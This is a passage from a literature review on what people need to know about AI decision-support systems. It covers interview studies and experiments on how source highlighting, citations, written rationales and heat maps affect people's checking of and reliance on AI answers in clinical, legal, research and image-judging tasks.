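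Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) found the same difficulty with performance figures in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (explainable AI). They interviewed 12 health professionals, most of them therapists, and 4 students about a system that assesses the exercises of people recovering from a stroke. The system uses a patient's joint positions to judge whether a movement is smooth and reaches its full range, and whether the patient compensates with other parts of the body.

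The interviews included a tutorial on the system. After an explanation of how the model works, participants saw the data for a new case and predicted the model's three verdicts. Only 3 of the 16 got all three right, and 2 got none. Together they made 29 correct predictions out of 48, compared with an average of 24 from tossing a coin. They understood the general idea of the system, but not well enough to predict its answers, and some researchers define interpretability as people's ability to make such predictions.

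The researchers also gave participants the model's F1-scores, which combine precision and recall and ranged from 77% to 82%. Most participants found it hard to say what score would be good enough. Those who named a figure mentioned 80% to 90%. One participant said 70% to 80% might do if therapists made the final assessment, but a system working alone would need at least 95%.

They asked for information that would help them interpret the scores, such as how often two therapists agree with each other, how the model does on difficult conditions, and how much time it saves. They also wanted a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them over time. A trial would show them the system's common errors much sooner than its rare ones, so it could not replace a written account of known failures. Some also wanted regular audits after the trial.

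### Bird-watchers and a phone app

The clinicians were judging systems that were new to them. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin by choice. Merlin is a phone app that uses AI to identify birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from people who knew almost nothing about birds or AI to ornithologists and AI developers.

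Before the researchers had shown them any explanations, participants asked for information that would help them use the app better. Eight wanted to see the app's confidence in an identification. One wanted it to mark the part of a recording where it had detected a species, because several birds often sing at once. This would be the audio equivalent of source highlighting, since the user could replay those few seconds. Some participants had already tested the app's limits by playing it other animals' sounds or their own imitations of birds, or by removing the location from a recording to see whether the answer changed.

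The researchers then showed them explanations of three identifications that Merlin had really made, one right and two wrong. The explanations came in four forms:

- a heat map over the photograph;
- similar photographs from the training data;
- a list of named features, such as a long beak, with a weight for each;
- boxes that matched parts of the bird in the user's photograph with parts of birds in known photographs.

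Fourteen of the 20 participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Others wanted to learn how to take photographs that the app could identify more easily. One asked whether the heat maps and similar photographs would lead anyone to take a different photo. The usual measures of reliance would miss these benefits because they record only whether a person followed the advice in a given case, not whether the person learned enough to need the app less.

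Fourteen participants liked the matched boxes best. Experienced birders identify a species by a few telling marks, such as a pale bar on the wing, and the boxes resembled how they teach each other. Many participants complained that the heat maps only highlighted the whole bird, and three said the maps did not show why the highlighted parts mattered.

An explanation that resembles human reasoning may still be unfaithful to the model. Two participants who knew about explanation methods asked whether the app would reason the way the explanations suggested. The researchers could not say, because they had no access to Merlin's model and had made up the explanations, as they told the participants. The participants' preferences therefore show which forms of explanation they found clear and useful, but are not evidence of faithfulness. Two participants also worried that a convincing explanation of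 a wrong identification would mislead people who were still learning.

Preferences also differed between settings. Merlin's users found similar photographs easy to understand but not very informative, partly because the app already shows pictures of each species. The therapists in Lee and colleagues' study ranked similar cases as the most useful form of explanation for getting to know a system, and one pointed out that therapists otherwise have to rely on their memory of past patients. For everyday decisions, their rankings were almost equal, at 33.9% each for similar cases and weighted features and 32.2% for counterfactuals. The tutorial had presented all three forms as ways to check whether an output was trustworthy, which may have led participants to see them that way.

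### Checking documents and sources

People who use AI systems to work with documents can often compare the output with the original, and they ask mainly where the output came from. In *EndoExtract*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) studied information extraction from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors write the reports as free text, and research assistants copy the findings into spreadsheets.

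The researchers interviewed two research assistants and watched them work. The assistants trusted numerical fields, such as the dimensions of the womb, but doubted fields that required interpretation, such as the type of endometriosis. Before entering anything, they highlighted the important passages by hand. The reports could be as long as 2,000 words, and comparing them with the spreadsheet for long periods tired the assistants and made errors more likely.

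The researchers built EndoExtract, a system based on a language model, around these observations. It processes the reports in batches, so staff can review the results later at their own pace. It fills in more than 150 numerical fields, which staff can check if they wish, and presents five interpretive fields that they must check. One click opens the original report with the relevant sentences highlighted. The researchers decided against detailed confidence scores because users would have had to keep assessing the model's uncertainty. Many of Merlin's users had wanted such scores, but they were identifying one bird at a time, while the research assistants had many fields to get through.

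Four experts (a sonographer, an epidemiologist, a health technology analyst and a research coordinator) then tried the system on a single report in a workshop. They described the work as checking and correcting instead of entering data. Highlighting made interpretive fields easier to check, but numbers still took effort to check because the user had to work out which part of the report each one belonged to.

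This raises a concern about the design, which makes checking optional for the fields that took more effort to verify. If a report describes two lesions, the model could enter the volume of the wrong one. The number would look plausible, and nobody would have to check it. The division between compulsory and optional checks follows what two assistants trusted, and Li and colleagues give no error rates that would show whether the model makes fewer mistakes in numerical fields.

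Workshop participants also feared that highlighting would encourage people to skim. According to the feedback, highlighting made it unnecessary to check every item, since a reviewer could concentrate on the fields that needed judgement. Skimming saves time if the highlighted sentences are the right ones, but a reviewer can miss a qualification two sentences later. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but EndoExtract has no way to limit it yet, and they did not measure how many errors reviewers missed.

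Highlighting also cannot mark a finding that the model missed. Workshop participants preferred a blank field to an unsupported value, and wanted the system to flag blank fields so that staff would not have to hunt for them. A flag shows that the model found nothing, but reviewers still have to read the report to know whether it missed something.

Omissions also troubled researchers searching the scientific literature. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, thought aloud while they explored papers. They used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks; Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise papers and extract information from them; and a tool of their own choice.

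Nine of the 15 complained that they could not tell where the tools' information came from or how the tools selected and assembled it. One did not know how many databases a tool covered, so could not report the search properly in a study. Another could not work out how a tool chose the papers it added after a search. This matters because a paper missing from the results might be irrelevant, or the tool might have failed to find it.

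Participants also wanted to trace individual claims to their sources, but it was not enough for a source to be real. One participant described citations that were probably real but unrelated to the topic. Seven objected to the confident tone of the answers, which gave no indication of which claims most needed checking.

The researchers watched people at work and saw that, when this information was missing, all 15 participants relied on signs of credibility such as a familiar author, a well-regarded journal or the number of citations. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, often more than once. Knowing the authors helps only people who already know the field, so newcomers have the weakest means of checking an answer and are also the least able to spot a bad one. The repeated checks also took up time that the tools should have saved.

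### Data work and systems of several agents

In companies, an explanation often has to satisfy more than one person. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 industry practitioners about how they plan, build and use models. They found that people in different roles frequently worked together to make a model interpretable, comparing their ideas of how it worked. Often the aim was for people in the organisation to trust each other as well as the model. For example, a data scientist might show a loan officer which factors a model uses, and the officer might object that one of them makes no sense for self-employed customers. To serve this purpose, an explanation must be clear to both and give the officer something specific to dispute.

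*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (Wang, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 data scientists about software that automates much of the work of building a model. They worried about their jobs being automated but expected human expertise to remain indispensable. A data scientist who uses such software is an end user of one AI system and the developer of another, so the two roles that Theis and colleagues separate overlap. To choose between the models that the software offers, the data scientist needs to know how it produced them, and may then have to explain the chosen model to a client.

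Contact between experts and developers may matter more than the explanations themselves. In the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) concluded from the literature that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. After studying scientists and software developers, Simkute recommended training and continuing collaboration with developers as a foundation for introducing explanations. The pathologists' introduction is consistent with this, since the team could write it only after doctors and engineers had worked out together what each needed from the other.

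Systems of several AI agents, in which language models with different roles pass work to one another, add a new need. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or tried such systems, eight in technical jobs and five in jobs such as product management or design. Several thought of the agents as a team of specialists.

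They reported that one agent's error could feed into another's work, that agents got stuck in unproductive loops, and that it was hard to trace why an agent had acted in a certain way. Suppose one agent extracts measurements from reports, another converts them to a common unit, and a third writes a summary. If the summary gives a tumour size of 140 mm instead of 14 mm, an explanation of the summary alone will not show which agent made the mistake. A person has to see what each agent received and passed on. Naik and colleagues therefore extend transparency to exchanges between agents as well as those between agents and people, and recommend points at which a person can step in.

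The participants had built many of the systems they described, so they wanted to trace errors partly because they were developers. Someone who only reads the summary may want only a link to the original report. All 13 participants worked for the same company, as did most of the researchers.

### Who needs which information, and when

Theis and colleagues point out that information needs differ in urgency as well as content. The table arranges the needs from these studies by when they arise.

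| Who | When | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and data scientists | While building or choosing a model | What does it use, and does that make sense to experts in the field? | Information on the model's internal operations, in a form that colleagues can discuss |
| Pathologists | Before first use | By whose standards does it grade, and what did its developers optimise it for? | Who labelled the training data, which errors the developers tried hardest to avoid |
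| Therapists | Before first use and during a trial | Is its score good enough, and what do we gain? | Agreement between therapists for comparison, results on difficult conditions, time saved |
| Pathologists | When unsure about a case | Should I reconsider my own grade? | Advice based on where the model is better than they are |
| Bird-watchers | At each identification | How sure is it, and would a better photo help? | A confidence score, the relevant stretch of a recording, tips for taking photos |
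| Staff checking extracted data | When reviewing a batch | Where does the report state this, and is anything missing? | The highlighted passage in the original, flags on blank fields |
| Researchers searching the literature | When choosing and citing papers | Where did it search, and why did it pick these papers? | The databases covered, the rule for selection, a source for each claim |
| Builders of multi-agent systems | When something goes wrong | Which agent made the mistake? | A record of what each agent received and passed on |

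Many of these needs concern the whole system, whereas most explanations in experiments on AI advice concern a single answer. Some experimenters do describe a system's strengths and weaknesses to people and measure whether their reliance improves. When people asked about a single answer, they often wanted to check it by going back to the source or seeing how likely it was to be right. Many also wanted reasons, and some found the usual explanations inadequate, complaining that heat maps do not answer "why".

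The question bank covers most of the table. Its performance category includes questions about how often a system is wrong, but the pathologists also needed to know how often it is wrong on the cases they get wrong themselves. A model that is right 90% of the time adds little if its errors fall on the same slides as the pathologist's. The bank also has no obvious category for questions about what a search or an extraction has left out.

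### Asking for information and using it

People do not always act on the wishes they express in interviews. Kim and colleagues gave Merlin's users a survey based on the question bank, with an added category that included social transparency. For every question, most or all participants said that they knew the answer or were curious about it. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten of the 20 said they had little inclination to go out of their way. Some would read documentation if it were easy to find, and one preferred to keep the mystery. Those willing to do more mostly had a strong background in AI or an unusual interest in birds. The survey alone would have shown the participants' curiosity but not how little effort many of them would make to satisfy it.

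People may also find it hard to say what would help them. Most of Lee and colleagues' participants struggled to say what accuracy they needed. The pathologists asked about the model's strengths and weaknesses, but the most useful answer depended on their own tendency to grade some cancers too high, which only a comparison with the model revealed.

The interviews cannot show whether such information improves decisions. The pathologists' study is one of the few to offer some evidence. All 20 pathologists received the introduction and a short weekly reminder, and 17 completed the survey at the end. When the researchers asked what had been useful, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2, and eight did not. Cai and colleagues then compared the accuracy of those nine pathologists with that of the other eight.

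| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who mentioned the advice | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The groups did about equally well without AI, so a difference in general skill probably does not explain the difference with AI. The advice could explain it, but so could attentiveness, if the pathologists who remembered the introduction were those who paid more attention to the system in general. Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after the study and say that it cannot establish a cause. To do that, researchers would have to give the advice to some pathologists, chosen at random, and not to others.

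## Experiments on extracting and checking information in text

Interviews show what people want to know about an AI system, but to find out whether that information helps, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others. Text suits these experiments because researchers can usually tell from the document whether an extracted value is right. They can plant errors, count how many people catch them and time the work. They can also compare the effect of evidence that people can check, such as the sentence a value came from, with that of a model's account of why its answer is correct.

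### How an extraction tool shows its evidence

*Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) describes ELICIT, a system for turning long documents into tables. It is a different program from Elicit, the tool for searching scientific papers. The researchers tested it mainly on sentencing remarks from British murder trials, the speeches in which judges explain a sentence. Scholars who study racial or gender bias in the courts need facts about victims and defendants that official records often leave out. The remarks can contain these facts, but they can be as long as 14,000 words.

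For the field "victim's sex", the system works like this:

1. The user sets a question, "What sex was the victim?", and the possible labels, male and female.
2. Five methods search the speech separately. In one, a language model picks out a passage that seems to answer the question, and a second model judges which label the passage supports. A cruder method looks for keywords that the user has listed, such as "Mr." for male.
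3. Each method proposes a label together with a snippet of the speech, in most cases with a score. The two-model method multiplies the probability that the passage answers the question by the probability that it supports the label. With 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the score would be 0.72.
4. ELICIT merges snippets that overlap and puts the strongest first. In the example that Butcher and colleagues show, three of the five methods had found the top snippet for "female".
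5. The user reads the snippets, opens a longer extract if they are unclear, and confirms a label.

One of the researchers checked 13 fields in each of 20 speeches this way and confirmed a wrong label in only five of the 260 cases. In one of these, the snippet showed the judge refusing to treat a lack of premeditation as a reason for leniency, and the researcher chose "not premeditated". The speech didn't support that label, because the judge later also refused to treat planning as a reason for severity. When a program chose among the same suggestions without a person, more than half of its labels were wrong in 4 of the 13 fields.

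Checking took 102 seconds per speech on average, regardless of length. Extraction by hand took longer for longer speeches, and ELICIT was about ten times faster for speeches of 4,000 words or more. But its recall, the share of the relevant information that ended up in the table, was only 56%. When each method could suggest up to three snippets instead of one, recall rose to 78% and checking time to 227 seconds.

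A person who sees only snippets cannot notice a fact that none of the methods found. The designers had a good reason for showing so little, which was to spare users from reading more than necessary about murders and, in a second test, about adults grooming decoys who posed as children. The evidence on ELICIT is also limited because only the researchers and their collaborators used it, and the person who checked the speeches had also extracted data by hand. The five errors in 260 therefore show what a motivated expert can achieve, and other users may do worse.

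### Full article, passages or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested people with no stake in the data. They recruited 162 Americans online and gave them tables that an AI had filled in from three popular-science articles about protecting threatened animals. Each table had five fields: study location, digital technology used, threats to the animal, main finding and recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

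The AI's answers were all accurate, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones and mixed in enough of them to make about 30% of the answers wrong. One article reported that leaving carrion out for predators had cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%.

Each participant had one of three kinds of support, with 54 people in each group:

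- the full article as a PDF, which they could search;
- three paragraphs from the article that shared the most words with the answer and the name of the field;
- an explanation of the answer by a language model, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
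| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08) and were about equally confident. But the people who read explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, while someone who judged perfectly would have accepted about 70%.

The averages in the table are enough to estimate how many wrong answers people accepted. About 30 of every 100 answers are wrong. Correct judgements are right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, so subtracting all accepted answers leaves wrong answers rejected minus wrong answers accepted. For the explanation group, this is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7. Since wrong answers rejected and accepted add up to about 30, the group rejected about 12 and accepted about 18.

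| Of 100 answers, estimated | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

By this estimate, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, hardly differs between the groups. The explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers. That matters when the answers go into a dataset, because a wrong answer that someone accepts stays there, while rejecting a right answer only means spending a little time looking it up again. Before anyone checked, 30% of the table was wrong. Among the answers people accepted after checking with explanations, about 21% were wrong, roughly twice the share with the other two kinds of support.

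All groups were similarly accurate in judging answers of one or two facts, such as the location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged answers significantly better than people with explanations. People with passages rejected more answers than people with the article, perhaps because three paragraphs were not enough to confirm a summary and they rejected answers when unsure. Irons and colleagues made this comparison only after the experiment, so it needs repeating.

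The way the researchers produced the explanations probably made them more persuasive than necessary. They told the model to justify why the answer was appropriate, although it still objected to some wrong answers. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They were therefore often reading an argument for the answer while believing it was an independent check. They rated the explanations no more trustworthy than other participants rated the article, but they trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than the other participants did.

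Professional data curators know their documents and care about the result, so Irons and colleagues expect that they may be less inclined to accept explanations, but the study cannot show this. It also leaves out people who do not check at all, because the researchers discarded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting information. Participants could not go from a passage to the full article, which many real tools allow.

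### Summaries of long documents

An extracted value comes from one or a few places in the source, but a summary draws on the whole document, so checking a summary means looking for missing statements as well as unsupported ones. Lawyers face this task with summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of sworn pretrial testimony that often run to hundreds of pages.

Source highlighting is the usual aid for checking information in text. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) added it to AI summaries of legal documents. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) report in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that it significantly raised legal experts' trust and shortened the time they spent editing. The experts may have edited faster because they found errors more quickly or because they checked less thoroughly, and the trust and time results don't show which.

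Farzi and colleagues object that highlighting leaves the lawyer to find and make the correction. Their prototype starts from the transcript instead of the summary. A language model lists the key facts in the deposition, each with its page and line numbers, and compares the list with the summary. A lawyer sees which facts the summary covers fully, partly or not at all, and can click through to the testimony. The prototype also grades citations. In one example, a summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited lines contained the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

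The prototype by Farzi and colleagues provides a list of missing facts, which ELICIT's users and the staff who tested EndoExtract on ultrasound reports lacked. But a language model writes the list, so the summary check will also miss any fact the model overlooks in the transcript. Farzi and colleagues do not report a user study, so it is unknown whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype.

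Designers can also force people to stop and review. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built CoSLR, a system that takes a researcher through a systematic literature review, from the research question to a written report based on retrieved passages. At three compulsory checkpoints, the researcher approves the search, chooses the papers and validates the report. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint and 19 chose 1 or 2.

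A user can pass each of these checkpoints with a single confirmation, so a person who already trusts the report can approve it unread. However, Islam and colleagues did not observe whether people checked, and a person who gave a rating of 4 might still read the report. Participants also did not know how accurate the system was, which makes it hard to call any rating too high. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more (ρ = 0.30). Researchers gave high ratings less often than other participants (30.0% against 43.5%), but with so few people this difference may be due to chance.

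### Citations for figures

A program cannot highlight a source sentence for a claim calculated from data. If a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a web shop's mobile customers in South Africa abandoned their baskets, the evidence is the difference between the 67.3% who put something in the basket and the 36% who went on to the checkout. Chatbots usually offer the code they ran, which many users cannot read. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents citations that open a panel with the steps and results in plain form.

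The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third saw the statements with the code and its output, and a third saw the statements with the citation panel already open.

| Average rating | Statement alone | With code | With citation |
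|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all ten statements right | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Experiment 2, six right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Experiment 2, four wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Participants who saw citations believed correct statements more and wrong statements less, as one would want from an explanation. In the second experiment, however, the citation group also saw the errors marked in red, both in the statement and in the panel. Every mark was correct and no error went unmarked, whereas a real detector would sometimes mark the wrong thing or miss an error. The −2.17 therefore shows mainly that people believe a reliable error detector, and is weak evidence about whether they would have found the errors by reading the steps.

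The code group gives a fairer picture of how people check statements without help. Its members had to find the errors themselves, and their average rating of the wrong statements was close to zero, the middle of the scale. That is better than the 1.63 average among people who saw only the statements, but it suggests that many were unsure or missed the mistakes. One member wrote that the facts mostly matched the code's output and so appeared accurate. In the first experiment, 17 of the 30 people in this group had little or no programming experience, yet the group rated the statements almost as highly as the people with citations did. Some of them may have been reassured by code they could not follow. Law and colleagues also asked how reliable the chatbot seemed and how well people understood its steps, but they did not ask anyone to make a decision using the statements.

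### Reasons written by a model

Researchers knew before chatbots became common that explanations can persuade people without informing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), they found that explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Language models have since made fluent explanations easy to produce, and just as easy for wrong answers as for right ones.

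Palod and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the text itself, so they chose problems that participants could not check. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges and recruited people who had finished secondary school. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

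| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only a model's answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. When they accepted an answer, it was wrong 47.3% of the time, a higher share than in any other group. Every kind of explanation helped people tell right from wrong. The full reasoning trace, which is the text that some models generate step by step before they answer, helped as much as arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided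 explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a milder conclusion.

The group shown two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference from the group without explanations was only about seven answers in a hundred, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. All groups remained far below the d′ of about 2 in the study by Irons and colleagues, where people had an article, extracts from it or an account of it, and the questions were much easier.

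Asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers. R1 did generate the traces on the way to its answers, even if researchers doubt that traces describe a model's computation faithfully. People's sense of understanding is therefore not a reliable guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

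The wording of a rationale matters apart from its content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to factual questions with step-by-step rationales, some sound and some containing a planted error. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions correctly answered no, but the flawed rationale first placed Miami in California. At the end of the rationale, the model said it was certain, said it was hesitant, or added nothing.

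People accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96% when the answer included a sentence expressing certainty, 91% when it had no sentence about confidence, and 84% when it included a hesitant sentence. The 12-point gap between certain and hesitant wording was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning, although the researchers had assigned the sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was right. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

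Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they read the steps to find where the reasoning went wrong, and some became wary when a rationale contradicted its own answer. Finding the error is easy in the Miami example because most adults know roughly where Florida is, but few participants could do it in the exam problems. People can therefore check a written rationale if they already know enough about the subject, but those who most need the AI's help usually know the least.

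### Evidence within reach

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources in an experiment where people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, reports that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, ask fewer follow-up questions and think better of the responses. Reliance on wrong answers was lower when responses included sources or inconsistencies that people could notice. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping people judge it.

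However, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that the sources worked partly through their reputation. Someone who sees a respected name beside an answer may adjust their judgement without reading the page. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had chosen pages with correct, high-quality information, but a tool that cites a respected page for a claim the page does not support would benefit from its reputation too.

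Warren and colleagues removed both obstacles by placing two short evidence documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict and leaving out the names of the sources. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or say that it needed more research. A third of them saw a written explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

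Participants could open the evidence with one click, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly, so the study did not find the rise in overreliance seen in other experiments. It cannot show that access to the evidence prevented this rise, because no group received explanations without the documents.

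People read less when they had a written explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the explanations must have caused this difference. The links between trust and reading in the same study do not establish cause in this way. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could where an explanation misreports a document, because people who stop at the explanation will not see the error.

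The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its correlations come from the same 208 people and are not independent evidence. Trust, which participants reported in a final questionnaire, was only weakly correlated with using the explanations (r = 0.26) and the evidence (r = −0.29). The link between trust and following the AI's verdicts is uncertain. The correlation was positive across all participants, but Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the AI, so both results are unlikely to be right, and one may have the wrong sign.

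The experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues suggest that evidence people can check affects them differently from reasons they can only read, but neither experiment separates the two cleanly. In the Irons experiment, the explanations usually supported the AI's answer, while the passages contained no opinion on it. People may have accepted more answers because a second AI seemed to agree with the first, and the reasons may have mattered little. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar effect with used-car prices, where people followed an AI more often when two of its readings agreed. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same second opinion, supported by quoted passages for some people and by prose for others.

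People also need evidence they can judge. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study complained that they could not fully trust documents without knowing who had written them, and some guessed the source from the writing style. They often took statistics as a sign of reliability, although unreliable documents can contain statistics too. The reliability of the source matters less in information extraction, where the task is to record what is in a given report. In fact-checking, the documents may be wrong, so a person who confirms that the AI has read them correctly still has to decide whether to believe them.

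## Experiments on judging images with AI

People can check a tumour size that an AI extracted from a report by comparing it with a sentence in that report. When they check an AI's judgement about an image, they can see the evidence, unless they are blind and use an app that describes photographs, but they may not know how to interpret it. Most experiments on such judgements before 2025 used single-task classifiers or presented human answers as an AI's. Few have tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text.

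### What an explanation of an image shows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI uses six features to decide whether a photograph shows a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. A yellow or orange eyebrow, a yellow or orange chest and plain sides point to Le Conte's sparrow, while a crest, a white throat and a striped chest point to the Savannah sparrow. Participants see the features as a row of boxes below the photograph. A designer could explain the same decision in other ways, but each form of explanation leaves some questions unanswered.

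| Form | What the user might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A glow over the bird's head | Whether the eyebrow, the crest or the grass behind the head mattered |
| Similar examples | Three photographs of Le Conte's sparrows | In what respect the birds are alike |
| Named features | "Warm-coloured eyebrow: yes. Crested head: no" | Whether something outside the list would have settled the question |
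| Text | "This bird has an orange eyebrow and plain sides" | Whether the classifier used these features |

A heat map weights each region of an image by its contribution to the label, but it doesn't show what the network detected there, so the user has to work that out alone. If the system mistook a bird's orange eyebrow for a white one and answered "Savannah sparrow", the map could highlight the same spot as it would if the system had identified the color correctly.

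Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs and showed them heat maps highlighting meaningful, irrelevant or random regions. The maps did not improve people's accuracy or their trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heat maps gave people limited help in predicting a classifier's answers. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, meaningless maps made people think the system was less accurate, so people notice when a map looks absurd.

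Named features give the user something to check, since anyone can see whether a bird's throat is white. But in an experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025), summarised by Mishra and colleagues, showing such features brought people's answers closer to the model's without making those answers more accurate. People's agreement with the model followed its actual performance only when they could correct the features. The features also have to distinguish the candidates. A user of the bird app Merlin, interviewed by Kim and colleagues, said that very few species differ in their feet, so a box drawn accurately around a foot explains little.

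### Where the system looked and what it concluded

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, studied the marked region and the reasons separately, using satellite images of buildings before and after a natural disaster. Relief workers need to know quickly how badly each building is damaged, and lay volunteers already help rate damage on public platforms.

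The researchers began by collecting explanations from people. They trained 60 online workers on 27 pairs of images, then asked them to rate the damage in ten more pairs as none, minor, major or complete. The workers marked the images and wrote explanations meant to convince other participants. Four ways of explaining were common enough to test:

- a causal story, such as inferring from signs of flooding that the water had damaged the building;
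- a comparison of the images before and after, which was the most common;
- the extent of the damage to the building itself;
- the number of damaged buildings in the whole image.

Another 60 people then rated damage with these explanations, which the researchers presented as an AI's. Each person judged four cases. In one, the rating and the marked location were both right. In two others, the rating was right but the mark was partly or completely in the wrong place. In the fourth, the rating was wrong. The information for each case appeared in five stages, and people gave a new answer at every stage:

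1. the two images alone;
2. the AI's damage rating;
3. marks on the images;
4. a written comment on each mark;
5. an overall explanation.

When the AI's rating was wrong, people who read a causal story recovered from the error better than people who read the other kinds of explanation (p between 0.001 and 0.035). Their accuracy rose steeply at the fourth stage, when the comments appeared. The marks alone had not had this effect, which would make sense if a marked region shows only where the system looked. One participant rejected the AI's reasoning as weak and took this as a sign that their own first rating had been right. People given the other three kinds of explanation changed correct ratings to match the AI's wrong one.

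Morrison and colleagues also report that when the rating was right but the mark was in the wrong place, people assigned causal stories moved their own marker to the wrong place more often than people assigned comparisons or accounts of the extent of damage (p = 0.019 for each). However, this happened at the third stage, before anyone had read the causal story, so the story cannot have caused it. The marks or the image are more likely causes.

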